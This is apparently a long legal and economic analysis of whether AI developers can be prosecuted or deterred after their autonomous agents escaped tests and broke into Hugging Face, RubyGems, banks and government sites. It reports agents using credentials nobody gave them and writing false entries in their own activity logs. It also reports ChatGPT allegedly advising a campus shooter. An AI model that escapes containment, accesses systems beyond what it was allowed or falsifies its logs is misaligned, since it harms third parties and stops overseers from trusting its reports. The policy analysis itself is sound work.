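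The attack on RubyGems in May perhaps did clearer damage. It involved hundreds of software packages and forced the registry to stop accepting new users for a time, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Independent researchers attributed it to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. But because this attack came earlier, OpenAI could more plausibly say it hadn't known what its agents might do.

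The best precedent for prosecutors is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. He hadn't meant to cause damage, and he gave the program no further instructions. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the law at the time required him to intend only the access. The case helps prosecutors show that a person can commit a hacking crime through software acting alone, but it doesn't solve the problem with OpenAI, because Morris designed his program to get into other people's computers.

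Mondaq also cites *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a judge let car owners sue over a software update that had damaged their cars' systems. Porsche had deliberately sent the update. The case was also civil and at an early stage, so the owners only had to allege intent adequately, not prove it.

Another possible charge is identity fraud under section 1028, which covers some misuse of credentials. It fits OpenAI poorly because the agents found and used the credentials without anyone telling them to. A more suitable defendant would be a criminal who gives an AI stolen passwords and tells it to log in.

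### Whether a prosecution could succeed

Former prosecutors disagree about whether the Justice Department should try to prosecute AI companies for attacks by their agents. Michael Zweiback, who used to run the cybercrime section of the federal prosecutor's office in Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that the department has laws it can use if a company tests its agents recklessly and they do substantial damage (*AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, published in the Los Angeles Times). He said the department would then have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Kiran Raj, a former senior department official, thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the attacks. He doubts that a court would treat an AI agent's intention as the company's.

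Leonard Bailey, who led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute. The department's manual supports his position, because it requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. The manual is a policy that the department can change and that does not bind judges, but a prosecutor who wanted to charge OpenAI would first have to satisfy this requirement.

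Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, makes the best argument on the other side. He told Johnson that only the first company whose agents escaped could say it hadn't known this might happen. He thinks a company that lets it happen again after the second, third or fourth incident is acting at least knowingly.

Kajunju's argument is convincing on recklessness but weaker on knowledge. Criminal law usually treats people as knowing that a result will follow if they are practically certain of it. Suppose a developer runs a million tests and expects agents to escape in about 80. The developer is practically certain that some agents will escape, but has no reason to expect an escape in any particular test. Carmakers similarly know that some of their cars will kill people, and courts don't treat them as murderers for selling cars. The argument is much stronger if the company keeps using a particular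 test environment after agents have escaped from it. For the Hugging Face attack, a prosecutor would need to show what the people who restarted the tests in July knew about the earlier escapes.

Ryan Calo of the University of Washington doesn't expect a criminal case to succeed, according to Khaleej Times. He said a defendant would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being "substantially certain the crime would occur". That is closer to the usual definition of knowledge, so his standard may be slightly too high for recklessness, though not for a conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Keith (2026) reported in *Panel* that experts at a panel in Washington in October also warned against automatically inferring a developer's criminal intent from an agent's unlawful act.

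### Whether federal authorities want a case

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, before any of this became public. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcement against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", and names the laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. The order most clearly targets people who deliberately use AI to commit these crimes. It can't create a crime or remove the need to prove intent.

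Kash Patel, the FBI's director, described a narrower target at a congressional hearing in September. He said the bureau needed to go after people who created models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", but couldn't punish people who had created something lawfully if a criminal then took it and changed it, the Los Angeles Times article reported. The Hugging Face attack fits neither description, since OpenAI had a lawful purpose and no outside criminal was involved. Still, his remarks suggest the bureau doesn't see the case as a priority. By late September it had announced no investigation of the autonomous attacks.

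Todd Blanche, the attorney general, left the possibility of charges more open when he said that the Justice Department would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law". His department, not the FBI, decides whom to charge. Most federal crimes, including those in the CFAA, have a five-year time limit for bringing charges, so a later administration could prosecute over the July attack until the summer of 2031.

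States have their own hacking laws and don't need the president's approval to enforce them. On 18 November Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. She didn't name the banks or the other companies. Arizona's computer tampering law includes an offence of *recklessly* disrupting a computer system, which might help her if agents disrupted a bank's services. But the offence applies only to a person who acts without authority, so she may face the same difficulty as a federal prosecutor.

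### Lying to officials and investors

If a person at the company lied about what the machine did, prosecutors can bring charges over the lie and avoid questions about the machine's intentions. These charges seem more likely to succeed than a hacking charge. No public evidence yet shows that anyone at a frontier developer committed one of these crimes.

It is a federal crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency, or to Congress in an investigation. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The statement doesn't have to be under oath, so the law could cover a letter to the FTC or a briefing for a Senate committee. A separate law sets a maximum sentence of 20 years for destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation.

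*GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reported in August that fifteen states had demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. That demand would make it hard for anyone at the company to explain a later deletion as routine. The agents' false entries in their own activity logs differ from such a deletion because no person is known to have ordered them. But an employee who knew the logs were inaccurate and gave them to investigators as accurate could be committing a crime.

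The closest precedent involves Uber. Hackers stole data on 57 million of its users and drivers in 2016, while the FTC was already investigating an earlier breach. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, didn't tell the FTC. He arranged to pay the hackers $100,000, and they signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. Prosecutors didn't have to show that Sullivan was to blame for the breach itself. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation rather than prison.

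Investor fraud is the other main possibility. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI has raised billions of dollars from private investors, whom the fraud laws also protect. Executives could be liable if they knowingly misled investors about something important, such as how often agents escaped or whether monitoring worked. Prosecutors' choice of victim can matter a great deal. In 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, who had never heard her sales pitch directly.

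SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI had made public only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it reported to the state. That gap alone isn't a crime, because companies don't generally have to publish every failure. It would be much more serious if someone had told an investor or a federal agency that there had been only 27.

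### When executives are personally liable

To convict an executive of a crime their company committed, a prosecutor normally has to show that the executive took part in it, ordered it or knowingly helped. At a large AI company, the people who make the decisions about a test may be several levels below the chief executive, who can plausibly claim not to have known about it.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine removes this defence for some offences. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rats in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970. They later found rats in its Baltimore warehouse too and wrote to Park about it. He assigned the problem to subordinates he trusted, but a second inspection of the Baltimore warehouse found rats again. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction for letting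 the company store food in dirty conditions. Prosecutors had to show only that Park's position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation, and that he had failed to do so. They didn't have to show that he intended it. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

Park's fine was only $250, but the doctrine can also lead to prison. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two executives of an egg company whose eggs had caused a national salmonella outbreak.

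The facts of the Hugging Face case would suit this doctrine well, since staff saw warning signs in May and the company's repairs failed to prevent the attack. But courts developed it for food and drug offences that require no proof of intent, and it doesn't remove the need to prove intent under the CFAA. The frontier AI statutes in California, New York and Illinois set only civil penalties for breaches of their safety duties. A prosecutor who wanted to use *Park* against an AI executive would first need a legislature to create a suitable crime. For now, executives face the greatest risk from what they personally tell officials and investors.

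### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida's case concerns what a chatbot wrote rather than what an agent did on its own. Uthmeier announced the criminal investigation on 21 April 2026, after a review of the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and injured six. The same review led to the civil suit. FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* reported Uthmeier's claim that ChatGPT had advised the man on guns and ammunition, and on when and where on campus he would find the most people.

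Uthmeier is relying on a Florida law that treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as if they had committed it. If the chatbot were a person, he said, it would face a charge of first-degree murder. His investigators must therefore determine whether OpenAI "bears criminal responsibility for ChatGPT's actions", according to his statement quoted in Scripps News' *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI, ChatGPT over FSU shooting*.

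Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on how it reports crimes to the police. They might use these to try to connect the chatbot's answers to people at the company. Gandhi's *OpenAI to face criminal investigation* reports that the subpoenas covered March 2024 to April 2026. The company had until 1 May to respond. OpenAI says that after learning of the shooting it found an account it believed was the suspect's and gave the information to the police, according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*.

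To convict OpenAI of aiding the murders, Florida would have to prove that someone acting for the company intended the crime, and no public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew about the plan. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the US Supreme Court declined to hold social media companies liable for aiding a terrorist attack, since they had offered the attackers the same services as everyone else. Florida could answer that ChatGPT wrote replies specifically for the suspect. That distinguishes the two cases, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI intended the murders. A charge of manslaughter by negligence might fit the facts more easily, though Florida law requires much worse carelessness for that charge than for a civil suit.

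By late September Uthmeier had turned most of his public attention to the civil suit. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described the investigation as one that could lead to criminal charges. No charges were publicly known by late 2026.

On 8 September Uthmeier also proposed a law that would criminally penalize companies whose chatbots engage in crimes, according to Espy (2026), *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*. WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) described the target as products that "aid or abet" crimes, which closely matches his theory about the shooting. OpenAI's lawyers would probably treat the proposal as an admission that existing law doesn't cover such cases. The new law couldn't apply to the shooting, because the Constitution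 forbids retroactive criminal laws.

### New offences in Congress and the British model

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill on 1 October 2026 that would directly address the gap in the CFAA. The AI Agent Accountability Act would set separate rules for operators, who run agents, and developers, who build them. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. Developers would face criminal as well as civil liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

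Under the developer rule, a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone intended to enter a particular computer. In a case like Hugging Face, OpenAI couldn't deny knowing that its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. The trial would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

"Had reason to know" is an unusually low standard for a serious crime, because it can cover people who never thought about the danger. When Hawley first outlined the bill in a newspaper article, he described a higher standard, under which prosecutors could charge companies that *know* their agents are capable of crimes and don't create reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly or "face prison time". Congress hadn't passed the bill when Dickinson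 Wright reviewed it on 9 November, and Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI.

Some other bills would do less about this problem, and others much more. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026), a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would double the fines for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering when AI is used, but a prosecutor would still have to prove the fraud. Hawley also led a bill with criminal penalties for companies that let chatbots have sexually explicit conversations with children or encourage them to harm themselves, Mollenkamp reported. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law. It was still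 in committee when Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* described it.

The Hawley–Murphy rule for developers resembles an approach Britain has used since the Bribery Act 2010. Under that act, a company commits a crime if someone associated with it pays a bribe for the company's benefit, unless the company can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors don't have to show that a director knew. In 2017 Parliament added an offence of failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion. A later offence of failing to prevent fraud has applied to large organizations since September 2025. A company convicted of any of these offences faces an unlimited fine, but executives can't be imprisoned for these offences.

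British juries don't always accept a company's compliance efforts as a defence. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, of failing to prevent bribery, even though the firm had discovered the bribes, reported them to the police and handed over its records. Skansen had argued that a small business didn't need elaborate procedures. The judge couldn't usefully punish the company because it no longer had any assets.

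None of these British offences would cover the Hugging Face attack as they stand. They don't include hacking, and the "associated person" who commits the underlying crime has to be a person, not an AI system. A legislature could adapt the idea by criminalising the failure to prevent an AI system from entering other people's computers. The biggest remaining difference from the American bill would be the burden of proof. In Britain the company has to prove that its procedures were good enough, while under the bill, as MeriTalk describes it, a prosecutor would probably have to prove that the safeguards weren't reasonable.

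### What prosecution adds, and what it costs

Criminal investigators can collect evidence that OpenAI reportedly refused to give California. If a judge finds probable cause to believe that a crime occurred, agents can search offices and seize computers without warning, before anyone can edit a record. A federal grand jury can demand documents and testimony in secret. A company cannot withhold its records because they might incriminate it, although individual employees can refuse to give testimony that might incriminate themselves. Prosecutors can offer those employees immunity for evidence against their superiors.

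Executives also have to serve a prison sentence themselves, whereas shareholders bear the cost of a fine on the company, and the company or its insurer may pay an executive's legal costs. A conviction also carries a stigma that a civil penalty lacks. It is hard to say how much this stigma would matter to a frontier developer, but these companies compete for a small number of researchers and might find it harder to hire them.

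One disadvantage of the criminal route is that prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, which is hard when the main events happened inside software. Criminal cases are also slow. Nearly six years passed between Uber's breach and Sullivan's conviction, and AI companies would replace their models many times in that period. A prosecution can also delay civil cases about the same events, because witnesses refuse to answer questions and judges often pause the civil cases until the criminal trial is over.

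Fear of prosecution may also discourage companies from looking for problems. According to Mondaq, Anthropic found its agents' intrusions into three organizations by reviewing its own test records, and two of the three hadn't noticed. If Anthropic's lawyers had expected criminal charges, they might have advised against such a review, or at least against publishing it. But the risk of prosecution also gives companies a reason to keep records. Mondaq advises them to record the risks, the containment measures and who approved a test with reduced safeguards, because this can help them defend against a charge of recklessness. Such records would give investigators some of the evidence they now lack, although a company that writes them with a trial in mind will probably write them to make itself look good.

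A conviction can also hurt employees, customers and shareholders who did nothing wrong. Prosecutors worry about this most when the company is large.

### Are some companies too important to convict?

Arthur Andersen is the usual example of a company destroyed by a criminal case. It was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as a federal investigation approached. The Justice Department indicted the firm in March 2002, and a jury convicted it of obstruction that June. Andersen then gave up auditing public companies, because federal rules barred a convicted firm from doing so. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. In 2005, when almost nothing was left of the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction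 because the trial judge hadn't properly told the jury that it could convict only if the firm knew it was doing wrong.

The Andersen case is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. The firm was already losing clients because of Enron, and hundreds had left before the verdict. An auditor's business depends on its reputation for honesty, so evidence that staff had shredded documents would have badly damaged Andersen even without charges. Unlike most businesses, Andersen also needed a legal permission that a conviction took away.

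Gabriel Markoff's *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) found no publicly traded company that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Cindy Alexander and Jennifer Arlen argued in 2018 that a conviction usually adds little to the reputational damage, because customers and investors react mainly to what they learn about the misconduct. Several of the world's largest banks also kept operating after guilty pleas. BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 to violating American sanctions and agreed to pay almost $9 billion, and in 2015 Citicorp, JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and the Royal Bank of Scotland pleaded guilty to manipulating currency markets.

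The studies show that a conviction alone rarely destroys a large company, especially if regulators want it to survive. They don't prove that every company could survive one, because prosecutors choose whom to charge and may have spared the companies most likely to collapse. In 2012 the Justice Department decided not to prosecute the bank HSBC for failures that had let drug cartels launder money, after British officials warned that charges could have serious financial consequences. The banks that did plead guilty had also obtained waivers from regulators that let them keep important parts of their business.

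A frontier developer would probably be in a better position than Andersen, because it needs no licence to train or sell models in most of the United States and a conviction wouldn't automatically take its products off the market. It could still lose customers, but many of them could switch to a rival's model, so they would suffer less than depositors in a failed bank. Employees and investors would be more exposed than customers. A sudden failure could also create a safety problem if the staff who guard the company's most dangerous models left before someone else took over.

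The strongest argument for sparing a frontier AI developer a conviction would be that the government depends on it. Federal agencies can bar a convicted contractor from new contracts, usually for up to three years, and losing OpenAI or Anthropic as a supplier might hurt the agencies as much as the developer. But the ban is generally discretionary, so the government could convict a developer and still buy its models.

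## How large a sanction must be to deter

An authority can take only a few developers to court, so a penalty has most of its effect on companies that never pay it. A developer tempted to skip a safety test will compare what it would save with what it might lose if an authority finds out. Under economists' simple model of this choice, the civil penalties in the American frontier AI statutes appear too small to influence a large developer.

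### The break-even probability

The economist Gary Becker published the standard model in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), which reprints the article, people commit an offence when they expect to get more out of it than out of using their time and resources in some other way. For a company that cares only about its average profit, this means that it complies when

g < pF

Here g is the gain from the violation, F is the size of the sanction and p is the probability that the company will have to bear it. The expected sanction is pF, which equals the gain when p is g/F, the break-even probability. If a violation is worth $10 million and the fine is $50 million, the fine deters only a company that puts its chance of paying above 20%.

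The chance that a violator pays a penalty depends on whether the authority discovers the violation, pursues it and wins the case. If an authority discovers half of all violations, pursues half of those and wins 60% of the cases it pursues, a violator pays only 15% of the time. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) point out in *Law, public enforcement of* that deterrence depends on the company's own estimate of this chance. Frontier developers have little to base an estimate on, because there is no record yet of penalties under the frontier AI statutes.

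In the simple model, raising the probability of a fine by a tenth deters as much as raising the fine by a tenth. Becker showed that this holds only for someone indifferent to risk. Someone who seeks risk responds more to the probability, and someone who avoids it responds more to the size of the fine.

A fine that meets Becker's condition makes a violation unprofitable. Polinsky and Shavell instead set the fine at the harm the violation causes, divided by the probability of a sanction. If skipping a test causes $500 million of expected harm and one violator in five pays, the fine should be $2.5 billion. A company would then skip the test only if doing so was worth more than $500 million to it. With this formula, the regulator doesn't need to work out what the company gained, but estimating the expected harm of a skipped AI test is at least as hard.

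### The same violation on each route

A hypothetical developer with a turnover of $20 billion could gain $100 million by skipping a required safety step. The table uses the maximum penalties already described to show what each route would need to deter the developer.

| Route | Maximum penalty in the example | What it takes to deter |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53, one violation** | $1 million | Impossible at any probability |
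| **RAISE Act, one repeat violation** | $3 million | Impossible at any probability |
| **EU AI Act** | 3% of turnover, or $600 million | A probability above about 17% |
| **FTC, no earlier order** | Usually no fine | Impossible at any probability |
| **FTC, breach of an order** | $53,088 per violation | At least 1,884 violations, even if the company is certain to pay |
| **California's Unfair Competition Law** | $2,500 per violation | More than 40,000 violations, even if the company is certain to pay |
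| **Federal prosecution** | Twice the gain, or $200 million | A probability above 50% |

The SB 53 result hardly depends on how a court counts violations. In the earlier example of a deficient framework and two late reports, even counting violations by the day gave a California maximum of only $90 million. The same method gave a New York maximum of $268 million, which would deter a developer that thought it had more than a 37% chance of paying, but a court is unlikely to count by the day.

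Under the Unfair Competition Law, the expected penalty for 40,000 violations matches the company's gain only if the company is certain to pay. If the chance of paying is one in five, the state would need 200,000 violations. A court could reach that number by counting each reader of a misleading safety claim as a violation, but not by counting each escaped agent. The state can also ask for the company's profits from the misconduct, but that alone doesn't deter, because a company that gives up its gain only when the state wins still profits on average.

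In this example, a single continuing breach of an FTC order would have to last more than five years before the maximum daily penalties totalled more than $100 million. The criminal fine for many federal offences can reach twice the gain or twice the victims' loss. A fine of twice the gain deters only if the probability of conviction is above 50%, which is hard to imagine given the obstacles.

Of the fines in the table, only the European one looks capable of deterring this developer, but 3% of turnover is the maximum and the actual fine could be lower. The Commission's 2018 Android fine on Google was less than half of the 10% of turnover that EU competition law allows. A fine of half the AI Act's maximum would be $300 million and would raise the break-even probability to 33%.

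The leading developers are now larger than the one in the example. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in September 2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. On a turnover of $70 billion, the EU maximum would be $2.1 billion, and a $100 million gain would stop being worthwhile once the probability of that fine reached about 5%. But a larger company would probably gain more by skipping the step. Because the cap depends on turnover in the previous financial year, the maximum fine on a fast-growing company also lags behind its size.

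### What a delay adds

An injunction can cost a developer more than any of these fines. Suppose a new model will add $2 billion a year to the developer's profit. A court order that delays its release by three months costs the company $500 million. The break-even probability is then 20%, even in a state where the statutory penalty couldn't deter at all.

A gain of $100 million might come from skipping a safety step that takes 18 days, since at $2 billion a year a delay of that length costs the company about $100 million. A developer that skips the step saves 18 days but risks an injunction that delays it by three months. It will comply if the probability of the injunction, multiplied by the length of the delay, exceeds the time it would save.

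Measured this way, the threat of a delay grows with the value of the model. If the model were worth ten times as much, the company would gain $1 billion by skipping the step, and even a certain fine of $600 million wouldn't deter it. But the three-month delay would cost $5 billion, so the break-even probability would still be 20%.

But the delay has to be much longer than the step the company skipped. If a judge only orders the company to do the missing work, the company loses the 18 days it should have spent on it anyway, so the injunction deters only if the company is certain to face one. The order also has to arrive before the company has replaced the model. Courts issue injunctions to prevent future harm, not to punish, so a judge who found that the company had fixed its testing would have little reason to impose a three-month delay.

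Sanctions from different authorities add up. A 10% chance of the full EU fine costs the company $60 million on average, and a 10% chance of the three-month delay costs it $50 million. Neither threat would deter the developer alone, but their combined expected cost of $110 million slightly exceeds its gain. This is an argument for having several enforcers, although the company will also spend more on lawyers and may receive conflicting orders.

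### Limits on raising the fine

In the simplest version of the theory, only the expected sanction matters, so the best policy is to save money by employing few investigators and imposing enormous fines on the companies they catch. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons for not following this policy, including that people consider a huge fine for a minor violation unfair and that a small chance of a high fine burdens anyone who dislikes risk.

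Penalties also need to rise with the seriousness of the violation, so that a company that has committed a small violation still has a legal reason not to commit a worse one. Economists call this marginal deterrence. A developer that already faced the maximum penalty for letting agents escape, for example, would have no legal reason not to hide the escape as well. Some penalties therefore need to stay below the maximum.

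Company size matters too. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) found that the best fine is generally lower than the wealth of the richest offenders. The likely reason is that a government has to detect violations often enough to deter offenders who can't pay much, and at that rate of detection a fine below the richest offenders' full wealth is enough to deter them. A small developer with a dangerous model is hard to deter with a fine capped at 3% of its turnover, though the AI Act's alternative maximum of €15 million helps a little.

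Wrong decisions weaken the deterrent effect of any fine. If the Commission brings one developer in five to a decision, whether or not it broke the law, and every decision is correct, the $600 million EU fine in the earlier example costs a violator $120 million on average. That is more than the $100 million gain from breaking the law, so the developer complies. If the Commission or the courts instead wrongly clear 20% of the violators and wrongly fine 10% of the compliant companies that reach a decision, a violator expects to pay $96 million and a compliant company $12 million. Breaking the law then adds only $84 million in expected fines, which is less than the gain, so the fine no longer deters. Vague safety frameworks make both kinds of error more likely, so they reduce deterrence even when the maximum fine stays the same.

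A government can also lower the fine for companies that report their own violations and lose little deterrence. A violator facing a one-in-five chance of a $600 million fine has an expected fine of $120 million, so it would confess if that meant a guaranteed fine of $119 million. It would still pay more than the $100 million it gained from the violation, and the regulator would learn about the problem without an investigation. Neither California's penalty clause nor Article 101 guarantees such a discount.

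### When the company can't pay

Coffee (1981) argued in *No Soul to Damn* that once a fine is large enough to bankrupt a company, raising it further adds no deterrence, whatever maximum the legislature sets. Suppose a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million illegally, with an 8% chance of being punished. The fine would have to exceed $12.5 million to deter it, which is more than the company has. Coffee called this limit the "deterrence trap" and thought it would be common, because companies can easily hide many of their crimes. He also expected judges to resist very large fines, since employees, customers and shareholders who did nothing wrong would bear much of the cost.

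The largest frontier developers could pay many times the fines in the table, so the trap does not arise for them when a violation is worth $100 million. The caps that legislatures chose limit the sanction instead. California's cap of $1 million is a thousandth of the smallest amount of property damage that SB 53 counts as catastrophic.

Suppose instead that a skipped test adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $500 billion. If the law punishes the company only after a disaster, the fine must be at least $500 billion to make the company take the full risk into account. Few companies could pay that, least of all one whose product had just caused the disaster. In a later article, *Crime and the Corporation*, Coffee described the same limit in legal terms, noting that shareholders can't lose more than they invested.

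A penalty for skipping the test works better here. The expected harm of skipping it is one thousandth of $500 billion, or $500 million. With a one-in-five chance of punishment, the fine would have to be five times that, or $2.5 billion, which the largest developers could pay. Polinsky and Shavell give limited assets as one reason to punish the dangerous act instead of waiting for the harm. The frontier AI statutes already take this approach, but their penalties are far smaller than the formula would require.

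Coffee also discussed an "equity fine", in which the company pays in newly issued shares. This suits a developer whose investors value it at many times the cash it holds. The fine would dilute the shareholders' stake without taking money from the budget for safety staff.

### Managers and the company's fine

The analysis so far has treated the company as one person making one calculation. Coffee thought this was unrealistic, because the manager who decides to break a rule usually isn't the one who pays the fine. He imagined a crime with a 40% risk of detection, which is too risky for the company. A manager with a 50% chance of losing his job for missing a profit target may commit it anyway.

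The equivalent at an AI developer would be a team leader who has to finish testing before a launch date. A $600 million fine on the company may matter less to her than being blamed for a delay. Coffee also described engineers who became so attached to a project that they suppressed bad safety findings, and managers who edited what they told their superiors. If that happens at a frontier developer, the executives who compare g with pF may not know that anyone is taking the risk.

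Economists reply that a company facing a large enough fine will supervise its managers and punish them itself. Coffee accepted the logic but doubted that this worked well in practice, since employees can hide misconduct from the company too. He also cited role-playing experiments in which businesspeople took greater risks in small groups than alone. Such experiments are weak evidence about real boardrooms, and Coffee thought the groups might have been more optimistic rather than more willing to take risks. In either case, Becker's result about gamblers suggests that more frequent inspections would deter these groups more than larger fines would.

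Personal liability would reach the manager directly, but the frontier AI statutes penalize only the company.

### Losses outside court

A company can also lose customers and investors when the public learns what it did. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) measured this loss in Britain, where regulators at the time normally announced a case only once, after setting the penalty. In the United States, news of an investigation usually leaks over months or years, which makes its effect on the share price hard to isolate.

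The researchers began with 341 enforcement announcements from January 2001 to January 2011. They removed individuals, unlisted companies and cases where the news had leaked or other news might have moved the share price, which left 40. They compared each company's share price over three days with the price expected from the market's movements. The shares fell 1.68% on average. Fines and compensation averaged only 0.26% of the companies' market value, and the reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines.

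The result depended on whom the company had wronged. In the 26 cases where it had wronged its own customers or investors, its shares fell by 2.62%. In the other 14, it had wronged third parties, for example by failing to guard against money laundering, and its shares rose by 0.24%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Customers have more reason to leave a bank that cheated other customers than one that harmed strangers.

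Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found a similar pattern in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), which examined 478 violations by listed American companies between 1980 and 2000. The companies' losses in market value were about as large as their fines, damages and clean-up costs. That left little that could represent damage to their reputations, perhaps because the people harmed by pollution often aren't the polluter's customers.

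Neither study included an AI developer. The British one had only 14 third-party cases, and most of its companies were financial firms, which depend heavily on trust. Still, the difference is large enough to matter. A developer worth $200 billion would lose $5.2 billion if its value fell by 2.62%, while the maximum EU fine in the example is $600 million. The $5.2 billion estimate is probably too high for a company this large, because Armour and colleagues found smaller reputational losses at larger firms. If the victims are third parties, the loss might be close to zero.

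Hugging Face was a third party in this sense, as were the Australian government websites that OpenAI's agents allegedly entered. OpenAI's reported revenue two months after the attack does not suggest that customers left in large numbers, but it also does not show how fast the company would have grown without the attack. There is reason to expect a stronger reaction than in the pollution cases, because a business that lets an AI agent into its systems might worry that an agent capable of attacking strangers could also damage its own files. The reputational penalty for a developer will depend on how far customers see an attack on someone else as evidence about the product they use.

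In a column on VoxEU, the British researchers concluded that regulators should impose much greater penalties for wrongs against third parties, because the market doesn't punish such wrongs. The American frontier AI statutes mainly concern catastrophic risks to the public, most of whom have no contract with the developer, yet they set some of the lowest maximum penalties a large developer faces.

### The enforcement pyramid

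Many regulators don't begin with a fine. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator tries to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

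They reasoned that companies break rules for different reasons. Some misunderstand the rule or lack the skill to follow it, and punishing them breeds resentment without teaching them anything. Others calculate as Becker described and will exploit a regulator that only persuades. By starting gently and escalating, the regulator can deal with both without knowing in advance which kind of company it faces. A severe sanction at the top makes persuasion at the bottom more effective, even if the regulator rarely imposes it.

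The threat of a hostile regulator deters a company only if the two expect to deal with each other again. A developer that gains $100 million by cheating today may end up worse off if a hostile regulator then costs it $40 million more every year. Frontier AI mostly meets this condition, since a handful of developers release new models every few months. In the EU, a single regulator deals with all of them. In the United States, several state and federal bodies share responsibility, and none handles all dealings with a developer.

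The regulator also needs a top sanction that the company believes it would use. The AI Act provides one by letting the Commission restrict or recall a model. Its procedure resembles the pyramid, with informal talks and information requests before binding measures and fines. The American statutes stop at a civil penalty, and SB 53's maximum is too small to make a large developer take a warning seriously. A licence that the regulator could revoke would fill the gap. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discussed licensing the deployment, and potentially the development, of frontier models, and giving a supervisory authority the power to punish violations. Several of the paper's contributors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which would have needed such licences. A government that depends on a developer's models might still hesitate to revoke its licence.

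Having enough time is the hardest condition to meet. The attack on Hugging Face came only about two months after the first warning signs at OpenAI, and a regulator that climbed the pyramid one step at a time would have reached the middle long after the attack. Anderljung and colleagues gave reasons to expect this problem with frontier models generally: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, and a model can spread so widely that nobody can withdraw it.

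Escalation comes too late if a violation causes irreversible harm. Becker's formula has the same weakness, since the government collects the fine only after the harm is done. For such violations, the regulator needs the power to stop the company before any dispute over penalties. American mine inspectors, for example, can order miners out of a dangerous area immediately. The Commission can also act before hearing the developer in urgent cases, but it has to know about the danger in time.

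Persuasion still makes sense for most breaches. If a developer's published framework is missing a section, the regulator can write to the developer, and write again if needed. Suing would waste lawyers it needs elsewhere. But if a developer restarts a dangerous test after AI agents have escaped from it, the regulator should order it to stop that day, before anyone has decided whether the developer intended harm.

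## How a negotiated settlement is made and what it contains

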